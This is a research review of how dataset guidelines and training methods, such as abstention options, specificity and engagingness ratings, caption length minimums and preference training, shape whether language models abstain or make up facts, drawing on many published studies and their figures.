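Questions written to be unanswerable may be easy to recognize. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) argued in *Natural Questions* that models could identify those in SQuAD 2.0 with little reasoning. Their own dataset, made at Google, uses questions people had typed into the company's search engine. These people had not written their questions from a passage, so a given page might not contain the answer.

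About 50 annotators read questions, each paired with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. They first rejected bad questions, such as ambiguous ones. For the rest, they selected the paragraph, table or list that contained the answer (the "long answer") and then, if possible, a short answer within it. They could mark "no answer" at either step. They found a long answer for 49% of the examples. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the other 51% because they considered deciding whether to answer a core part of the task.

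Annotators who were allowed to abstain disagreed about when to do so. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people annotate the question "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Twenty selected a phrase from the page, often a version of "to the lungs", and five decided that no short answer was adequate. The "no answer" label also covered pages where the information was present but spread over many paragraphs, so it did not always mean the evidence was missing.

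Training on these labels did not always help a model, either. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues adapted DocumentQA to the new dataset, they first tried adding special passages to represent a missing answer. They got better results by training only on questions with answers and then withholding any answer that scored below a threshold. So a developer can sometimes add abstention after training, if the model's scores are lower when it is wrong.

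Later processing can also undo a guideline that allows abstention. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (2019) describes a version of Natural Questions for models that answer without being given a page. It keeps only questions with short answers of at most five tokens, which left 79,168 for training, compared with 307,373 examples in the original training set. Annotators could write "no answer", but this version contains no examples with that label.

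### "Provide your best guess"

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015), an early dataset of questions about images, had a stricter rule than SQuAD's. It has ten answers to each question, each from a different crowdworker. Workers who didn't know an answer, such as the breed of a dog, were told to "provide your best guess". If a question made no sense, they were to try their best to answer it anyway. They were also warned that work that didn't follow the instructions would be rejected.

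Workers could still report doubt by clicking "no", "maybe" or "yes" after each answer to indicate whether they thought it was correct, but this rating was separate from the answer. "Don't know", "unknown" and "not sure" together made up only about 0.14% of the answers for photographs.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the effect of removing doubtful answers by keeping only those marked "yes" and dropping questions with fewer than five such answers out of ten. Their best model's accuracy fell from 57.8% to 56.6%. The filtering removed nearly 7% of the questions, which may explain some of the loss. The scoring may also explain some of it. A model's answer counted as fully correct if at least three of the ten workers had given it, however unsure they were, so a model could raise its score by learning to guess as people do.

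Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018) changed this protocol in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, which used more than 31,000 questions from blind people who had photographed something with a phone and asked about it aloud. Many of the photographs were blurred or missed the object they were asking about. Gurari and colleagues again collected ten brief answers per question, but told workers to write "Unsuitable Image" if the picture was too poor and "Unanswerable" if it didn't contain the answer. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half the workers gave one of these replies.

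The researchers then compared three model architectures, each trained in three ways. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three architectures.

| Training | Unanswerable questions | Yes/no questions | Other questions, except those about numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA 2.0 only | 6–7% | 58–61% | 14–16% |
| VQA 2.0, then VizWiz | 77–78% | 67–68% | 28–29% |
| VizWiz only | 80–81% | 60–61% | 26–27% |

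The models improved by far the most on unanswerable questions. Their accuracy on the other questions held steady or rose, so they were not calling everything unanswerable. This is some of the clearest evidence that data collected under a more permissive rule can produce a model that abstains, but the datasets differed in more than their instructions. VQA's question writers could see the image and VizWiz's could not, so VizWiz had far more unanswerable questions. The models trained only on VQA 2.0 also chose from a fixed list of 3,000 answers, which included few of the common answers in VizWiz. They may have failed on some questions because the list lacked the needed phrase, not because they had learned to prefer guessing.

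### Missing answers in 2026

Chatbot developers now train on much broader data than these datasets, and some include questions the model should decline to answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents a group of open-source language models, describes labeling factual questions "[IDK]" when public information cannot answer them reliably. Examples include questions about the calories in a particular product and questions about current statistics that give no date.

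Current models also do much better on SQuAD 2.0 itself. *SAGE-QA* (2026) reports that a Claude model and a Gemini model answered between 8.5% and 11.3% of the dataset's unanswerable questions. Open-weight models without further training answered between 28.9% and 51.1%. Fine-tuning three of them reduced both these errors and needless abstentions.

Models do much worse on multiple-choice questions when the correct option is missing. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 four-option questions from MedMCQA, a set based on Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced the correct option in each with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and asked five models to choose an option and state their confidence.

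| Model | Correct on the original questions | Chose "Insufficient information" | Chose a wrong option with confidence above 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 38.2% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 23.8% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 18.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 75.0% | 15.6% | 82.8% |

All five models picked a wrong option on most of the questions. GPT-5 had the best accuracy on the original questions and one of the lowest abstention rates, although it was much less likely than the others to be confidently wrong. None was among the newest models in 2026.

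The wording of the new option may have made the models look worse at abstaining than they were. Removing the correct diagnosis from the list takes no information out of the question, so a model that can identify that diagnosis might reasonably reject an option stating that there is too little information to determine it. "None of the above" would have been more accurate.

Clearer instructions help. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right option from mathematics questions, told models to abstain if no option was valid, and stated a penalty for wrong choices. Nine models still chose an invalid option between 9.9% and 52.2% of the time. GPT-5 did so 11.6% of the time, compared with about 81% in the medical study, though the studies differed in subject as well as instructions. When told only about the penalty, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose an invalid option on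 31.2% of the questions it had consistently answered correctly before. Telling it that there might be no valid option cut this to 9.1%. The model could solve these questions, so lack of knowledge probably does not explain the remaining errors.

Offering an explicit "none" option also affects how often models abstain. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), models without that option answered 17–100% of reading questions whose answers the researchers had removed. With it, the range fell to 10–56%, but ten of the eleven models also abstained more often on questions that did have an answer.

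Tahermazandarani and colleagues suggest that models favor ordinary options because they were trained mostly on tasks where a correct answer exists. They call this explanation "possible" and "plausible" but did not test it.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning made models more likely to answer math problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. When such problems made up 10% of the training data, the models became better at recognizing them, with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. Raising the share to 50% could make the models worse at problems that had an answer.

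## Chat datasets that ask for engaging, specific replies

Crowdworkers who write conversations for training chatbots have to keep the other person interested, whereas those who worked on SQuAD only had to select an answer in a paragraph. Chat workers are often told to write engaging or specific replies, which can discourage them from writing "I don't know" even if the instructions never mention it.

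### An expert who is eager to talk

For *Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018), Dinan, Roller and colleagues at Facebook collected 22,311 conversations to train chatbots that could use knowledge from an encyclopedia. In each conversation, one crowdworker, the "apprentice", played a curious learner, and another, the "wizard", played an expert who could see passages from Wikipedia. Dinan and colleagues planned to replace the wizard with a trained model.

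The wizard's instructions began, "You have just met the other person, who seems quite curious", and described the wizard as eager to discuss a topic with them. Before each reply, a search system offered about 61 sentences from Wikipedia. The wizard clicked on the most relevant one, or on "no sentence used", and then wrote the reply. The wizard was told not to parrot the sentence and to present what they knew "in a fun and engaging way, if possible".

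Wizards chose the "no sentence used" option 6.2% of the time. It let them report that the passages didn't help, but they still had to write a reply. The instructions, as Dinan and colleagues describe them, did not cover questions that the passages left unanswered. Wizards were free to admit ignorance, and one did in a published example about lifeguards, writing "that's about the extent of my knowledge". The same reply mentioned time spent around beaches, which may have been true of the crowdworker but would be false coming from a chatbot that had learned to imitate the reply.

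### How much the source supported

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) checked whether the sentence a wizard chose supported the reply. They left out replies where the wizard chose none. Two linguists sorted a sample of 200 replies into five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The sentence supports everything in the reply | 24.1% |
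| Partial hallucination | The sentence supports only part of the reply | 42.3% |
| Hallucination | The sentence does not support the reply | 19.7% |
| Generic | The reply is vague and conveys no facts | 5.3% |
| Uncooperative | The sentence supports the reply, but the reply is misleading or unhelpful in the conversation | 8.5% |

By this count, 62% of the human-written replies were wholly or partly unsupported. When four trained crowdworkers judged a larger sample of 4,000, the figure was 74.4%.

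These figures count a true fact as a hallucination if it was missing from the chosen sentence, so they do not measure how often wizards wrote something false. Opinions, feelings and personal experiences also counted, and made up about half of the hallucinated content. A wizard who named a favorite Harry Potter film was probably telling the truth, but a model that learns to make such statements is making them up, because it has no favorite films or childhood memories.

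Plain admissions of ignorance were rare. The generic class, which included both "I'm not sure about that" and "Sounds good", made up only 5.3% of the sample. A reply that admitted ignorance and then gave a fact from the source counted as supported. For example, when an apprentice wondered where dragons came from, one wizard wrote "I'm not sure" and added that they feature in the myths of many cultures. The instructions are one possible reason for the low figure. Another is that wizards had few occasions to say "I don't know", since apprentices asked a question in only roughly 13.9% of their turns.

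Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL on the conversations, and the same linguists judged 200 replies from each model. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI language model. DoHA has a separate mechanism for reading the source, and CTRL uses control words to steer GPT-2 toward objective, supported statements.

| Writer | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total unsupported | Supported but uncooperative |
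|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human wizards | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 7.1% |
| CTRL | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 42.0% |

GPT-2 exceeded the human share by 19 percentage points, and its replies were more than three times as likely to be wholly unsupported. Asked about cinematography, it wrote, "I've been doing the art of photography for over 15 years now." DoHA's excess of 6.5 points could be due to chance in samples of this size. CTRL made fewer unsupported statements than the wizards, but often by copying the source whether or not it fitted the conversation.

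Imitation alone would not make a model worse than its training data. Dziri and colleagues suggest several other causes, including habits from pretraining and random word sampling, but did not test them. They also suspect that the datasets' design "encourages informativeness over faithfulness". The audit cannot confirm this because it included no conversations that differed only in their instructions. In CMU-DoG, a dataset of conversations about films, some workers had to persuade their partner to watch one, and 66.5% of the human replies were unsupported. The request for "fun and engaging" replies is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

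### New instructions for the same conversations

The same research group came closer to testing the instructions by having crowdworkers rewrite part of the dataset. In *FaithDial* (2022), Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues redefined the wizard as a bot that may use only the source and must phrase the information conversationally. If the source doesn't contain the answer, the bot must say it doesn't know and continue the conversation with what the source does contain.

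In one conversation, the apprentice asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard originally claimed to love surfing. In the edited version, it says it can't surf because it is a "virtual bot", then describes how surfers ride a wave toward the shore.

The new rules still did not allow a plain "I don't know". Dziri and colleagues define a reply u as faithful if there is a set Γ of statements from the source such that

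Γ ⊨ u, with Γ not empty

where ⊨ means that u must be true if everything in Γ is true. Since Γ can't be empty, every faithful reply has to draw on at least one fact. Workers had to add sourced content to generic replies, so an admission of ignorance was acceptable only in company with a fact.

The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies. Three other workers judged 500 edited replies and found 94.4% faithful. In a sample of 45 conversations, 48% contained something that couldn't be answered from the source. Half of the resulting admissions of ignorance were replies to factual questions about the topic, 30% to personal questions and 20% to requests for opinions. Much of the editing therefore taught the model not to pose as a person, rather than to recognize when a fact was missing.

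Dziri and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, on each version of the data and had three people rate 200 of its replies.

| Measure | Trained on Wizard of Wikipedia | Trained on FaithDial |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported replies | 55.8% | 23.2% |
| Generic replies | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Cooperativeness of faithful replies (1–4) | 2.97 | 3.63 |
| Engagingness of faithful replies (1–4) | 1.72 | 2.33 |

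Unsupported replies fell by more than half even though FaithDial's training set is only about a third as large. Generic replies stayed rare, and raters found the faithful replies more engaging. A hallucination detector trained by Dziri and colleagues showed a larger fall, from 46.5% to 4.3%. But it was trained partly on FaithDial's own edits, so it may have classified some replies as supported by the source because they matched the style of those edits.

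The improvement carried over to TopicalChat, another set of conversations. T5 trained on FaithDial gave unsupported replies there 41.0% of the time, compared with 71.4% for T5 trained on TopicalChat itself. But raters found the FaithDial model's faithful replies less cooperative and less engaging.

The result most relevant to abstention comes from 200 questions that the source couldn't answer. A model trained on FaithDial handled 83.2% of them properly, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. However, the two models also differed in training method. The first had extra training in telling faithful replies from hallucinated ones, while the second ignored examples that it found unusually hard to fit. When Dziri and colleagues used the second method on both datasets, unsupported replies to ordinary test prompts fell from 42.5% with Wizard of Wikipedia to 24.2% with FaithDial.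 Changing the data therefore reduced unsupported replies even with the same training method, but this doesn't show how much of the 50-point gap the data explains.

FaithDial is good evidence that different written instructions can produce a model that makes up less. It does not isolate the effect of the instruction to admit ignorance, because no version of the dataset dropped only that rule and kept the other changes. The instructions also removed the wizard's human persona and barred it from bringing in outside facts. Quality control was also strict, as workers had to pass a 20-question test and a linguistics student checked their work daily.

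### Google's specificity label

Rules for rating replies, like rules for writing them, can discourage abstention. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meena, a Google chatbot, and two questions for judging it. Crowdworkers first decided whether a reply made sense and, if it did, whether it was specific to the conversation.

The second question was meant to keep bland replies from scoring well. Some chatbots of the time answered "I don't know" to many inputs, and they would have done well if raters had judged only whether replies made sense. To show this, Adiwardana and colleagues built GenericBot, which answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters judged 70% of its replies sensible and none specific, compared with 62% and 39% for the chatbot DialoGPT. Averaging the two scores put DialoGPT ahead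 by 51% to 35%.

GenericBot said "I don't know" regardless of what it knew, so a label that exposes this is useful. But the label also penalizes a chatbot that says "I don't know" because it doesn't know. Adiwardana and colleagues call such a reply "boring and unspecific" without separating the two cases. They also found that even people's replies were specific only 69% of the time in the same test, and they attribute this partly to a momentary lack of knowledge.

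*LaMDA* (2022), in which Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues describe Meena's successor, includes the raters' instructions in full. Their example of an unspecific reply is "That's nice", in response to someone who loves tennis, because it "could be used in dozens of different contexts". Raters were to choose "Not specific" if they were in doubt, "or if the reply seems at all generic". The instructions do not mention "I don't know", but it fits almost any question, so a rater who followed them would mark it down even without personally disliking hedged answers.

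For Meena, the label served only to evaluate the model, which learned by predicting replies in social media conversations. For LaMDA, Google also used it in training. Crowdworkers labeled replies from 6,400 conversations, and the model learned to predict their labels. It then wrote several candidate replies to each message, discarded those it predicted to be unsafe, and ranked the others by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

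where each P is the predicted probability that raters would give the reply that label. The same predictions served to cut 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue down to 800,000 that were safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and LaMDA trained on those as well. Replies like "I don't know" were therefore at a disadvantage both when the model chose what to say and in the examples it imitated.

The ranking formula shows roughly how large the disadvantage is. A sensible "I don't know" scores at most 3 points, because a reply that isn't specific can't count as interesting either. A specific answer scores 4 points if raters find it sensible, 5 if they also find it interesting, and 0 if they don't find it sensible. In the break-even formula, p > (b + c) / (a + b), an answer that is specific but not interesting has a = 4, b = 0 and c = 3. Guessing therefore scores higher on average when the chance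 of being right is above 3/4, so abstaining can still be the better choice when the chance is lower.

This assumes that raters notice every error. The instructions did tell them to mark factually wrong replies as not making sense, but asked them to use common sense and did not tell them to look anything up. If raters miss a fraction m of the errors, wrong answers earn 4m points on average, so b = −4m and the threshold becomes

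(3 − 4m) / (4 − 4m)

The threshold falls to 1/2 if raters miss half the errors and to zero if they miss three-quarters. It would also be lower if raters often judged "I don't know" not sensible, as they did with GenericBot's replies.

In a conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA drafted a reply saying that she had inspired the painter Miró. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, while Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. The claim was specific and likely to arouse curiosity, and a rater would have had to know or check the dates to reject it.

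### What happened to LaMDA's factual claims

Outside sources supported more of LaMDA's claims after tuning that rewarded specific replies, which suggests that the reward did not mainly teach the model to invent things. In the largest version, tuning for quality and safety raised the share of specific replies from 49.8% to 77.1%. Groundedness, the share of replies with factual claims that authoritative sources could support, rose from 57.9% to 67.9%. Thoppilan and colleagues measured groundedness on 784 turns taken from Wizard of Wikipedia.

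Groundedness leaves out replies that make no factual claims, so it could rise even if the model abstained less and made more false claims overall. The share of all replies with supported factual information, which rose from 41.3% to 50.5%, helps rule this out. Dividing these figures by groundedness implies that about 71% of replies made factual claims before the tuning and about 74% afterward. Replies with unsupported claims therefore fell from about 30% of the total to about 24%.

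These figures count against the idea that a specificity label must make a chatbot less truthful, but they reflect several changes made together. The tuning also rewarded sensible replies, weighting sensibleness three times as heavily as specificity, and filtered out unsafe replies, including some kinds of misinformation. Either could have offset harm from the specificity label, and there was no run without that label. *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue* (2024) still treats specificity and attribution to a source as goals that can conflict.

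Google raised groundedness further, to 73.2%, without dropping the label. Crowdworkers looked up the model's claims and rewrote its replies, and LaMDA learned to do the same with a search system. In the Gascoigne conversation, the final reply replaced the claim about Miró with a sourced one, that she had practiced Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. A chatbot with a search system can look up what it doesn't know, which can be better than guessing or abstaining.

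A reply can admit ignorance and still be specific. When someone asked Meena for an Oscar-nominated film, it replied that it was "not too familiar with recent Oscar winners" but had wanted to see *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Adiwardana and colleagues picked this conversation as a good example, so it shows only that Meena could produce such replies. Like the replies that FaithDial's workers had to write, Meena's admits ignorance and then offers something relevant.

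### Deleting refusals from instruction data

Some developers removed abstentions after the data had been written. In 2023, the makers of uncensored versions of open-weight chatbots deleted refusals from instruction datasets, which pair users' requests with example replies. One was a version of WizardLM, a model built on Meta's LLaMA and fine-tuned on 70,000 pairs written with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The uncensored version's model card on Hugging Face describes the deleted material as replies "that contained alignment / moralizing". The aim was to produce a model without built-in alignment, so that others could add their own.

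The filter removed more than moralizing replies. In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils* (2023), the software developer Willison found that the filtered version was missing 15,026 of the original pairs, more than a fifth of the total. The filtering script deleted any reply containing a phrase from a long list. Some phrases, such as "prioritize ethical", point to moral objections, but the list also included "I'm sorry," and "I am an".

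In one of the deleted pairs, the user asked for the most frequent digit in "a given text" but didn't supply the text. The model apologized, said it could not answer without the text, and asked for it. This was a correct response to missing information, like replying "no answer" when a passage doesn't contain one, rather than a refusal on moral grounds or a gap in the model's knowledge.

Willison saw other pairs that looked like accidental deletions, but did not count how many of the 15,026 admitted ignorance or pointed out missing information. The phrases he quotes do not include "I don't know", so an admission without an apology could have stayed in the data. The same kind of filtering also affected conversations people had shared from ChatGPT. In *sharegpt dataset*, the Hugging Face user winglian asked for a model trained on a version of that data with fewer "as an AI model" replies. Chatbots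 use that phrase both to introduce moral refusals and to explain that they lack current information.

Willison compared the datasets but did not test the models trained on them, so we have no measurement of how the deletions affected hallucination. In earlier experiments, Luo and colleagues found no consistent effect from deleting influential training examples, but those results may not apply to the WizardLM filter, which deleted a much larger share of the data and chose it by wording. A direct test would compare the filtered model with one trained on data with only the moral refusals removed. The test would include questions with missing information and questions that neither model could answer.

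## Length minimums in captions and long answers

A minimum length of eight words prevents annotators from answering just "I don't know", even if no rule explicitly forbids it. People who write image captions have often worked under such a minimum, and people who write example answers for chatbots may have to expand short answers into paragraphs.

### The COCO caption instructions

Microsoft COCO (Common Objects in Context) is a set of photographs from Flickr, most of which show several everyday objects in a natural setting. For *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), Chen, Fang and colleagues collected more than a million captions for these photographs from crowdworkers. They instructed workers to "describe all the important parts of the scene" and to write at least eight words.

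Other instructions barred workers from describing unimportant details, guessing what had happened before or after the photograph, or suggesting what a person in it might be saying. The published list does not include a way to decline a picture.

The eight-word minimum probably led few workers to invent anything, because someone who can see the picture can easily write that much about it. One published caption, "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building", has ten words and names only two objects.

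The minimum also affects how researchers score models, because COCO's scoring compares a model's captions with the workers'. BLEU, one of the scores, counts matching words and phrases, then multiplies the result by a penalty if the model's captions are shorter than the workers':

e^(1 − r/c)

Here r is the length of the workers' captions and c is the length of the model's. If the workers' captions have at least eight words and the model's captions average four, the penalty multiplies the score by at most e^(−1), or about 0.37. A model that named only what it recognized could lose most of its score because its captions were short.

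*Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (2020) used the same eight-word minimum "to encourage rich content", and an automated check blocked shorter captions. However, workers could report a poor-quality picture with stock text instead of writing their own description.

### Objects that are not in the picture

Captioning models sometimes mention objects that the picture doesn't contain, an error called object hallucination. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure of it called CHAIR, which has two versions:

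CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with a hallucinated object / all captions

The measure covers 80 types of object. An object counts as present if COCO's labels list it or a worker's caption mentions it. In one example, a model described a woman talking on a cell phone "while sitting on a bench", but the image had no bench. The caption mentions three objects (a person, a phone and a bench), so its CHAIR_i is 1/3, and CHAIR_s counts it as one caption with a hallucination.

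On the standard COCO test set, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions included a hallucinated object, depending on the model. Training a model to maximize CIDEr, another score based on similarity to the workers' captions, often increased this share. For the TopDown model, it rose from 8.4% to 13.6%. The caption with the invented bench received a CIDEr score of 0.87, while a correct caption that ended with the phone received 0.54.

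The evidence on length is mixed. Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious correlation between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate. But hallucinated objects tended to come late in the sentence, on average as the sixth word of nine. Models may have been filling out the sentence with whatever usually came next. For example, a hallucinated dining table often followed the word "sitting". The models that hallucinated most also made errors typical of a program that predicts each word from the preceding words alone.

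Nobody appears to have isolated the length rule as a cause. Doing so would require collecting captions of the same pictures with and without the minimum, then training a model on each set. The models that Rohrbach and colleagues compared were all trained on captions written under the same eight-word minimum.

### From eight words to ninety seconds

Newer caption datasets require much more detail. For *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), annotators described each picture aloud for at least 60 seconds, and later for at least 90. At a typical speaking rate of 150 words a minute, 90 seconds is about 225 words. *DenseAnnotate* (2025) also has a 60-second minimum, and its annotators must label at least five objects in each picture.

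A person can probably describe a detailed photograph for 90 seconds without making anything up, but a model may recognize less of what is in it. *Less is More* (2024) identifies this gap as a source of hallucination. A model ends its reply by producing a special stop token, and captions that describe more than the model can recognize train it to continue when it should stop.

Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested whether length itself causes hallucinations. They had three models describe 500 COCO pictures, and hallucinated objects appeared mostly toward the end of the replies. Hallucinations appeared earlier when they cropped the pictures to about a third of their area and, in a separate test, when they described part of each picture in the prompt and asked for other details.

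Errors appeared earlier when cropping left the model less to describe, which would not be expected if they only built up with length. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models start to invent things when they run out of objects they recognize, although cropping might also have made the remaining objects harder to identify. The inventions were fairly predictable. When the researchers gave each model five different prompts about the same picture, only about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in just one reply.

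### Five known facts, ten required

The same thing can happen in writing. Suppose a model knows five facts about a person and has to write a biography with ten. It could repeat itself or add irrelevant material, but if it guesses, and each guess has a 20% chance of being right, it will get one of the five extra facts right on average. In general, if the model knows k facts, must supply n, and guesses correctly with probability g, the expected share of correct facts (the factual precision) is

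(k + (n − k)·g) / n

| Facts required | Expected correct | Expected false | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% |

A human writer can look up five more facts instead of making them up. But if the model doesn't know those facts, training on them may still teach it to make things up, as Kang and colleagues found with short answers. Here, it may learn to invent as much detail as the biography contains.

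Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They requested biographies of 183 people and varied only the word count. An automated checker split each biography into individual claims and checked them against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google. Factual precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For 140 topics other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

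These declines are much smaller than in the example. If the number of claims grew in proportion to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in the additional 400 words were correct, so GPT-4o could still add many accurate claims about most of these people.

Zhao and colleagues then tested three explanations for the decline:

- **Early errors cause later ones.** They put a factual error in the first sentence and had the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% without the added error.
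- **A long text is harder to continue accurately.** They had the model write a 200-word section on the person's career after a section on early life. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words barely changed precision in the second (92.5% and 92.3%).
- **The model runs out of facts.** They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 400 words split between two parts. Splitting the text raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, for example from 82.5% to 85.4% for early life and personal life.

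The last test is the most informative because it keeps the total length constant and changes only how much the model must write about each subject. It supports the idea that length matters mainly when the model lacks the knowledge to fill it. But Zhao and colleagues could not inspect GPT-4o's knowledge directly, and they tested only one model.

### Long answers as a symptom

Much of the other recent evidence is correlational. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of models that interpret chest X-rays, longer replies were more likely to contain hallucinations (a correlation of 0.44). Length did not help identify hallucinations among replies to narrow questions, which were all short. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) also found that wrong answers tended to be longer, and suggests that models elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent, in which case the error would cause the length.

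Experiments that change the prompt can mislead too. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), setting a length of 256 tokens in the prompt was accompanied by a drop in hallucination rates from 83.6% to 12.3% for one chat-tuned model and from 72.8% to 14.8% for another. The new prompt also changed the structure of the answers. The high initial rates suggest that an answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a single false claim. If so, shorter answers would have lower hallucination rates even if each claim were no more reliable. When each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 30 claims has a 79% chance of containing an error, compared with 23% for an answer with five.

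*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compared 50 concise, 50 neutral and 50 verbose answers based on retrieved documents. The concise answers were more faithful to the documents than the verbose ones, but adjusting statistically for length reversed the order. The concise prompt's advantage therefore came from brevity, not from better use of the documents. The unadjusted result is more relevant for judging a length rule, because such a rule changes the length of answers.

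Models may also treat a short text as incomplete when nobody has asked for more. In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), models edited doctors' replies to patients to make the replies more empathetic. When the original was under 200 characters, the edited version contained 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts. For most models, precision was 12 to 23 percentage points lower on short replies than on long ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept its precision between 90% and 95% at every length, so added detail isn't always invented.

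### Training on detailed answers

In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues at Meta and the University of Waterloo tracked factual precision across two stages of training. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers to 3,200 instructions. They then trained it on pairs of its own answers using direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer without a separate reinforcement learning step. The model judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. The table shows average results for 183 biographies.

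| Stage | Correct facts | False facts | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, shown five examples | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| After fine-tuning on human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| After preference training | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |

Each training stage added more than twice as many false facts as correct ones to the model's biographies. Fine-tuning added 5.8 correct facts and 13.3 false ones, and preference training added another 3.5 and 8.2. Preference training also made the biographies 22% longer and answers to general instructions 64% longer.

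A smaller experiment separates unfamiliar content from length. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on biographies that it had written either from memory or with retrieved documents. The documents made the training biographies more accurate, but the model trained on those biographies was less accurate, with a precision of 35.7% compared with 37.9% for the model trained on biographies written from memory. The two models made almost the same number of claims per biography (about 37 and 35), so length explains little of the difference.

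Preference training had a much larger effect. When Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer the document-based biographies to those written from memory, precision fell to 23.5%. Neither experiment varied a written length rule, and the preferences came from programs, not from people following a guideline.

### How much of the reward was length

Preference training can also reward length directly. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with RLHF on three preference datasets. They grouped the replies by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. Any gain beyond that came from the shift toward longer replies.

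| Preference data | Who or what chose the better reply | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human annotators | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| RLCD | An automated method | 59 → 94 | 27% |
| Stack | Upvotes on a question-and-answer site | 203 → 257 | 53% |

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a simple length target:

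reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

For WebGPT, the target length was 156 tokens, so a reply of 156 tokens earned a reward of 1 and a reply of 78 tokens earned 0.5, regardless of content. Simulated judges preferred the resulting model to the original in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for a model trained with the usual learned reward. On the other two datasets, the length reward did slightly better than the learned reward.

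The judges were language models, which may favor length, but that bias can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the model trained on the length target averaged 118 tokens per reply. Picking the longest of eight replies from the original model raised the average to 141 tokens, but those replies won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues did not measure whether longer replies contained more false claims.

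The preference data favored longer replies only slightly, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by length, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model predicted the human choices only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. A reward model can thus turn annotators' slight preference for longer replies into a strong one, even if no guideline mentions length.

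### A published rule for longer answers

The guidelines for Aya, a volunteer project that collected instruction data in 65 languages, do mention length. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that they urged contributors to turn short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. Contributors could write new examples or edit existing ones, and they rated one another's work.

Editing made answers 25% longer on average, and 40% longer if another Aya contributor had written the original. Answers also became longer after the project introduced a quality score halfway through, although that score encouraged more editing in general. Longer examples got somewhat higher approval from other contributors (a correlation of 0.27).

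One Portuguese example asks for the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia. The reply answers Salvador, then adds the year the city was founded, the fact that it was Brazil's first capital, and the name of its historic center. A model that knows only the answer would have to learn the added facts or learn to produce statements that look like them.

Singh and colleagues wanted models to write long, natural text, especially in languages with little training data, and they left out existing datasets that might yield one-word answers. They also warned that longer answers are not necessarily better. Their figures describe the data, so they don't show whether the rule made any model less accurate.

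### The case for requiring detail

A model can avoid most false claims by saying very little. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write ten answers to each training question and fine-tuned it on the most accurate one. Across six test sets, the share of its claims that were correct rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of correct claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Lin and colleagues found a similar drawback when they trained only for factual accuracy. A judge model chose their standard model's answers over the newly trained model's about 59% of the time.

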